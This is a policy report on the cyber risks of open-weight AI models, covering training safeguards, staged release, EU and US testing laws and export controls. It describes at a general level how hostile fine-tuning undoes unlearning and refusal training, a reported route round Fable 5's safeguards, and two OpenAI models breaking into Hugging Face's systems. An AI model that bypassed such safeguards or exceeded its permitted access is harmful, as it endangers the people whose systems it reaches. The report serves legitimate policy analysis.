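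Removing enough training material to make a model bad at cyberattacks would therefore risk making it bad at programming. This is a commercial problem because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, the coding ability customers value can also be used for cyberattacks. Defenders would lose too. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, found with its own models. Filtering out enough material to prevent GLM-5.3 from being used in attacks would probably have prevented these discoveries as well.

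Removing texts about more specialised cyber knowledge, such as techniques for turning a particular type of flaw into a working exploit, might hinder a novice. But security researchers publish a great deal of this material, and an attacker could paste it into the prompt or let the model look it up. The filtered biology models failed in that situation. Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

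A developer can also choose not to train a model deliberately for attack skills. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities do not appear without specific training, and it criticises researchers who treat scores on simulated attacks as one more benchmark to improve. GLM-5.3 is a difficult test of this idea because descriptions of how it gained its cyber ability differ. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. In the model card, Z.ai calls the ability "emergent" and says that it grew faster than expected as post-training expanded. Both accounts can be true, and neither shows how good an attacker the model would have become through programming practice alone.

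### Training that resists tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it hard to restore a dangerous ability through later fine-tuning. In some versions, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and keeps adjusting the model until the simulated attack stops working. Related methods, called unlearning, are meant to erase knowledge a model has acquired.

The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues write in the November 2025 update that fewer than 100 training examples can reverse unlearning, and Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject were enough. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, fine-tuning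 on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking. The methods that last longer tend to damage a model's fluency and general knowledge.

The gap between claimed and tested resistance probably has two causes. Many of the methods seem to suppress knowledge without removing it, so a little training brings it back. And a developer who prepares a model for one type of attack may leave it open to others. *TamperBench* (2026), an attempt to standardise testing, provides a public set of tools and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Until developers routinely submit their models to tests like these, regulators have little reason to trust claims of tamper resistance that come only from the people who built the defence.

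### Separating risky knowledge into modules

A newer method leaves the risky material in the training data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to a removable part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM, which adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, for example, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but training updates the module more often than the general weights. Deleting the module afterwards should remove most of what the model learned about virology.

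For an open-weight release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing and keep the complete model for vetted users. Filtering would require a separate, expensive training run for each combination of subjects, while one training run of a GRAM model with four modules provides sixteen combinations.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity. Deleting modules worked nearly as well as filtering the material out of the training data. The resulting model also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one, while a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost all of the removed knowledge. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training data, which is encouraging because nobody can label the whole internet accurately.

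These results do not yet show that anyone can remove hacking skill from a strong model. The largest GRAM model had only 5 billion weights, and Anthropic has not used the method in its Claude models. Roland and colleagues averaged their main results over several combinations of subjects, so a clean separation of virology could hide a poorer separation of cybersecurity. Anthropic adds that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do in practice, and that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Cyberattack skill is an obvious candidate, because a model that has lost its module of security texts can still program, and programming may be most of what a cyberattack requires.

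### Staged release

Since none of these safeguards reliably survives publication, some developers delay releasing the weights and first offer the model under supervision. Thinking Machines describes a possible sequence that starts by giving defenders early access through a hosted service to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted users can then fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and selected safety researchers can examine its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before the weights are released. Hosted fine-tuning carries more risk than ordinary use because customers can change the model's behaviour, but the developer can still monitor them and withdraw access. Thinking Machines would move to the next stage only if the evidence supported it, and it accepts that some models may never reach the last one. It has not yet said what evidence would be enough. Özcan and colleagues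 also argue for release in tiers, with each step towards openness depending on demonstrated safety.

Engineers have also proposed technical compromises between publishing a model and withholding it. A developer could keep some layers of a model on its own servers and publish the rest, or encrypt the model so that it runs only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues are cautious about both approaches. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and current methods for this kind of encryption can handle models with only tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models have.

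The most prominent staged release was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, told Reuters he knew of no previous case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

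Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions on use. *GLM-5.3*'s page on Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits.

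The delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start and the company a last chance to reconsider. Anthropic's testers later got past the published model's safeguards easily, which suggests the delay did little to make it safer. A staged release can protect only people who use the extra time to repair their systems, and two weeks is short for that.

### The framework of November 2026

Tse and colleagues tried to turn such decisions into a procedure in recommendations that Concordia AI and Z.ai published jointly in November 2026. They adapted an earlier framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. Many of its precautions assume that the developer controls access to its model. Tse and colleagues identify where that assumption fails for open weights and suggest alternatives.

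Developers are to consider four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, and how well society could withstand the harm. The model crosses a threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. An open-weight model should reach the threshold at a lower capability than a closed one, because publication increases the number of possible attackers and removes the developer's controls. The developer then assigns the model to a zone.

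| Zone | Which models belong in it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Models whose remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after others have removed their safeguards or retrained them for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Models whose risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users or a hosted service while assessing whether to publish the weights |
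| Red | Models that cross a red line, for example in cyberattacks | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

The rule usefully judges a model by its altered versions. Tse and colleagues call testing under hostile fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. They also ask developers to review periodically whether releases that were each acceptable have together raised the risk too far.

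The framework's zones have no numerical boundaries. Tse and colleagues prefer an overall judgement to a separate test for each of the four considerations, and they expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. The framework is voluntary, unlike the testing duties in the European Union's AI Act, and developers judge their own models. Z.ai staff helped write the framework, which cites GLM-5.3 as a good example of a staged release but doesn't say which zone the model belonged in.

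Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below the frontier. This standard loosens as closed models improve, so an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would eventually qualify for the lighter checks, although it could still attack any system whose defences had not improved since April 2026. The absolute red lines should catch such a model, but only if the lighter checks are good enough to detect that it has crossed one. If a developer discovers after publication that a model has crossed a red line, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that hosting sites, users and others limit the damage.

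## Laws on testing before release and their treatment of open models

The European Union requires developers of the largest AI models to test them, whether or not they publish the weights. The US federal government invites developers to submit models for testing but does not require it, and the invitation reportedly covers only leading closed models. California and New York require large developers to disclose how they assess risks, whether their models are open or closed. No law in force in these places requires developers to get official approval before publishing weights.

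### The European exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including by offering it for download. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data.

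Article 53 exempts developers of open models from the first two duties, because someone who publishes a model has already disclosed much of what the documentation would contain. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a developer that forbids commercial use, or requires very large companies to ask for permission, loses the exemption even if anyone can download the weights.

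The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most capable models and could do serious damage across the EU. The Act's preamble gives offensive cyber capabilities as an example. Publishing a model's architecture does not reduce these dangers. The preamble also says that compliance measures may be harder to carry out once an open model is public, and that early notice of a planned open release is therefore especially valuable.

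Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers often know before training ends, because they plan their use of chips in advance. They can then argue to the Commission that their model is an exception.

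The presumption does not cover OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model unless OpenAI used faster, less precise arithmetic for much of the training. The model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train on H100s, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Running at that speed without a pause, the chips would have performed about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, some way below the threshold.

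Training compute is easy to count before a model is tested, but it is an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) reduces the compute they need even further. Total training compute also does not show how much went into the kind of post-training that made GLM-5.3 much better at exploits than GLM-5.2.

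The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. But the panel may not notice the danger of an open-weight model until after its weights are public.

### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code or comply with the Act in another way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

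The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. This risk covers large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute to it by making such attacks much easier for people with little skill, or by making skilled attackers much more effective, for instance by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities.

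Signatories to the Code define levels of risk in advance and decide which they would accept. They then test the model and may release it only if the remaining risk is acceptable. Testers must draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and safeguards must withstand hostile pressure, such as the Code's example of fine-tuning. For an open-weight model, this in effect requires worst-case testing, which few developers have reported doing.

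Many of the safeguards and follow-up measures in the Code depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

| Measure in the Code | What becomes of it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | It carries over to every copy, though attackers may be able to teach the model the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | It carries over, but users can remove it |
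| Monitoring requests and filtering answers | It works only where a host chooses to run it |
| Limiting access to vetted users | It stops working |
| Protecting the weights from theft | The duty ends, because there is nothing left to steal |
| Watching for misuse | The developer loses its own records and has to rely on public traces, such as malware and online forums |
| Restricting or withdrawing the model | The developer can remove its own download page, but existing copies still work |

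The Code mentions keeping weights private at first as one form of staged access. It also excuses a signatory from protecting a model's weights if a more capable model is already free to download, on the reasoning that theft would then add little marginal risk.

Its timetable suits closed models better. Signatories must send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. If they act in good faith and send an interim version, they can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office could still demand changes to a closed model after reading the full report, but by then an open-weight model might have been public for two or three weeks, too late for the office to prevent its release.

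### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures, and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million; under the Act, the higher figure applies. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028, but these powers took effect on schedule.

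The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. No fine against a developer of an open-weight model appears to be public as of early December 2026.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office also depends on developers to tell it about problems. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

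### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. These partners use the early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

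The order does not mention open models, but it defines covered models by their capabilities, so an open-weight model could qualify. It also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval before a model's release.

Officials showed AI companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Fortune (2026) adds that the government asked for near-final models rather than early versions.

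Press accounts differ on the scope of the exemption. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article, Ramkumar (2026) reports that it covers open models made by American companies. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report that it covers open models in general. The difference matters little in practice because Ramkumar also reports that only makers of closed American models would have to submit anything, so foreign open models are outside the framework on either account.

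The exemption may also be temporary. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by China's state news agency Xinhua, says that exempt models might face review later if their capabilities jump. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to do so. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the range of models covered among the things outsiders could not establish.

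Ending the exemption might not cover the most dangerous open-weight models. If "state-of-the-art" means as good as the best current models, a model six months behind them would not qualify, however much damage it could do. A fixed capability threshold would avoid this problem, and the order allows the NSA to set one.

Developers of closed models may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. They may have been thinking of June, when the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) calls chaotic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. If so, the government puts more pressure on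 companies that can withdraw their models after release than on those that cannot.

### Why the administration favours open models

The administration wants American open models to spread around the world. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that officials cite benefits for cost, research and privacy. The White House's AI Action Plan adds the strategic argument that leading American open models could become global standards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think tank told Axios that the administration seems to fear a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition.

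Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued against regulation at the Black Hat security conference on the day officials presented the framework. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development and innovation" and be out of date within 48 hours. He instead wants a flexible structure for government and companies to exchange information and respond quickly to problems.

The argument about speed has some force against rules with fixed numbers, as the EU's compute threshold shows. It is weaker against a duty to test, because regulators can update the tests without changing the law, much as agencies are to maintain their classified tests under the order. Cairncross's alternative also depends on responding after something goes wrong, which is much harder once the weights are public.

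The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption by arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically would create paperwork without equal protection. They do differ, but that is a reason to test an open-weight model before its release.

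### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for open models. It applies when a developer makes a model available for others to use, copy or modify, which includes publishing the weights. The full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Companies with lower revenue that have trained a model of this size have lighter duties.

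SB 53 does not require any particular test, so a developer could comply without fine-tuning its model as an attacker would. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight and they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A criminal who directs a downloaded model step by step might therefore cause great harm that the developer had no duty under SB 53 to anticipate.

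New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with the same revenue threshold and no exemption for open models. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Reporting deadlines have little effect for open-weight models, because the developer may never hear about an incident on somebody else's computer.

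Massachusetts legislators have considered going further. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes two versions of a bill there. The version Anthropic endorsed would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed the version without these provisions.

Congress has not made testing compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill covers open models because it applies to any release outside the developer's custody.

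Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in June that would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations, publish the results, and give at least one independent evaluator access to their most capable models. Anthropic suggests several ways to stop unsafe models, such as fines, bans on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Of these, only restrictions on models already in use would fail completely for published weights, but a ban on further releases would also come too late for the model that prompted it.

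Any compulsory scheme in the United States would probably be challenged in court. The Constitution protects freedom of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including speech protections in any licensing regime regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

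### The dispute over testing every capable model

In late July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting to outlaw open models to protect its own sales. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied the accusation and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

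Amodei argues for testing models rather than banning businesses from using them. Criminals who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would not stop them, but it would shield American AI companies from competition. Testing assesses a model's danger directly, wherever the model comes from. Amodei thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, but wants to use tests to determine whether a given model is too risky and whether safeguards can offset that risk. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

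Many technology companies had signed an open letter supporting open weights, apparently the one published by Microsoft (2026). It argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It says open weights let a wide community examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control over their own systems, but not that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's main counterexample was biology, where an attack might take little time but a defence might take years. For cyberattacks, it is harder to judge whether attackers or defenders benefit more, which supports Amodei's point that somebody should measure the risk before release.

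Opponents object first to the cost. A worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss requires specialists, practice material and more computing power than a university laboratory could normally afford. Thresholds can exempt small developers, but that includes any whose model turns out to be dangerous. Amodei's statement would cover every model that is capable enough, while Anthropic's June proposal would cover only large companies, although it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

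The objection that testing favours established companies has more support. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI already test their models extensively and employ staff to deal with regulators, so a testing requirement would cost them relatively little. They would also gain customers if it delayed free alternatives. Their interest in the outcome is a good reason to have someone else write the tests and set the thresholds, though it does not make the argument for testing wrong.

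Voluntary and secret rules can favour established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the White House preview and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published. But some observers told Fortune that exempting open models could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. In a comment reported by TechCentral.ie, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, says that the United States has no predictable testing process set out in law, and that a voluntary one for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

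The hardest objection to answer is that an American testing law might slow American open models while Chinese ones reached the same users. The most capable open-weight models of 2026 came mainly from China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is also in China's interest. A similar agreement on cyberattacks is less likely, since states use them against one another.

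### A model published from abroad

Suppose a company with no office or assets in Europe or the United States trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. The company earns $200 million a year, spends less than $1 billion on research, and has never trained a larger model. The model can build working exploits without help. The company publishes the weights under a licence with almost no conditions, and thousands of people have copies within a day.

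EU law required the company to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The company also had to appoint a representative in the EU, because the open-source exemption from that duty does not cover models with systemic risk. The AI Office can start testing without the company's cooperation because it can download the model. If the results are bad, it can fine the company and demand that it withdraw the model. The maximum fine would be €15 million, since that is more than 3 per cent of the company's turnover ($6 million). But the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and the downloaded copies would still work even if the company paid.

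The company could also try to avoid the Act by excluding the European market in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that then built the model into a product for European customers would itself take on the developer's duties. This gives legitimate firms a reason to stay away from the model but does not affect attackers, who have no product to sell and no reason to obey a licence.

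Under the American framework, the company doesn't have to submit anything, because its model is open and participation is voluntary anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models. CAISI could test the published weights, as it did with GLM-5.2, and warn the public, but it could have tested them before release only if the company had offered.

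Neither state law nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply, because the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's proposal has a threshold low enough to cover the model but would exempt the company as too small. If the company had used ten times as much compute, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the lighter Californian duties would apply, and American authorities would face the same difficulty as the Commission in making a foreign company pay.

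An American company that published an identical model would also be exempt from the federal framework and both state laws. In Europe it would have the same duties as its foreign rival, but it would probably have customers or assets there that the Commission could reach. The Commission could therefore effectively enforce the law against only one of the two companies, although attackers could download either model.

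## Export controls on model weights

Governments use export controls to stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad without permission. In June 2026 the United States applied them to AI models for the first time, and in October China proposed similar controls. Neither country has used export controls to stop a developer from publishing weights. American rules do not cover published technology, and under China's draft a developer seeking to publish a restricted model would usually get a licence almost automatically.

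### Why American rules stop at publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. It keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. An exporter uses the item's code, destination, recipient and intended use to determine whether it needs a licence. BIS can then grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

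If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the employee's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for exports that would not otherwise need one. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

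The regulations do not apply to most technology and software that has been "published", meaning that anyone can get it and is free to pass it on. Material can be published through libraries, open conferences or public websites. The exemption protects open research. It also reflects how licensing works, because officials judge a particular recipient when they decide on a licence, and a file on a public website has none.

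Oddly, this means a company may need a licence to send controlled model weights privately to one foreign firm, but does not need one to post the same weights publicly for the whole world.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to its control list for the first time. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that California later used. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), companies could send these weights to firms from a group of close American allies without an individual licence. Those firms could store the weights outside the allied countries only in facilities that met BIS's security standards, and not at all in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

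BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. If a foreign data centre used controlled American chips to produce a closed model above the threshold, the weights and any fine-tuned version would fall under American rules. Cloud companies that helped foreign customers train such models had to ask whether the customer planned to export the result.

BIS exempted open-weight models for two main reasons. It judged that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time, and the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in restricting a capability that anyone could download. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened the American controls on closed models by publishing the weights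 of a strong model.

The controls on weights never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule would burden American companies and offend the many countries outside the group of close allies. Since then, the United States has had no general export control on model weights, though BIS can still restrict particular recipients and uses, or impose restrictions on a particular company by letter.

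### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

BIS wrote such a letter to Anthropic shortly after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order applied "until further notice". Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

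Lutnick did not explain what the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published evidence that would settle how serious it was.

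The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic switched off both for everyone. It had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The next day, 13 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, advertising it as a model that any business could download and run without regard to borders (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls."

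Members of Congress questioned whether the order was legal. Lutnick had relied on two powers in the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure for emerging technologies, and what evidence it had of a military intelligence use. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

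Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, it also allowed access for those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether, and customers regained access on 1 July.

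Lawyers still disagree about whether Anthropic had exported anything. The weights stayed on servers the company controlled, and foreign customers received only the model's answers. In 2009 BIS had advised a cloud company that selling computing capacity to foreign customers was not in itself an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises this question and calls it odd that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence services in a few countries. The order applied to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own engineers.

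The case is good evidence that a government can take a closed model away from its users within hours, but it offers little evidence about whether doing so prevents cyberattacks. No public record connects the shutdown with an attack that failed or never happened, and defenders lost the models too. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on the day of release, people around the world would have copied them before the letter arrived, and Lutnick could not have recalled those copies.

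Graylin and Rosenwasser call the releases in China, Brazil and Japan responses to American policy. Sakana's advertising supports this, but a laboratory can't build a model like GLM-5.2 quickly, so the directive could at most have influenced when Z.ai released it and how the company presented it. GLM-5.2 also didn't fully replace the missing models, since it was still months behind the best closed ones.

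The wider claim, that the shutdown drove foreign customers towards open models, is plausible but harder to establish. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that on OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Low prices and better models could explain much of that growth without the directive. Still, losing access to Fable 5 for 18 days gave foreign companies a new reason to want models that nobody can switch off.

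### China's draft controls of October 2026

China controls technology exports through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. They can export any other technology freely after registering the contract, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (MOFCOM) statement *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025).

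On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), excludes any technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

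Two of the AI entries deal directly with cyberattacks. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. A commerce ministry spokesperson said malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and would endanger everyone if it reached non-state groups.

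The draft also sets general thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, for these thresholds. Companies could not export models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data".

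The spokesperson explained that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface keeps the model itself, so it needs no licence. A company that installs the model for a customer abroad transfers the technology, so it needs a licence. A company can get an automatic licence if it installs the model in its own cloud abroad, where it keeps more control, or if it makes AI technology open source.

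The Chinese draft therefore differs from American practice most sharply on hosted services.

| How a foreigner gets the model | United States | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosted service | Normally no licence, but Commerce required one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | No licence |
| As a private copy of the weights | A licence only for certain recipients and uses, or if BIS writes to the company | A licence for restricted models |
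| By downloading newly published weights | No licence | An automatic licence for restricted models |
| By downloading weights that are already public | No licence | No licence |

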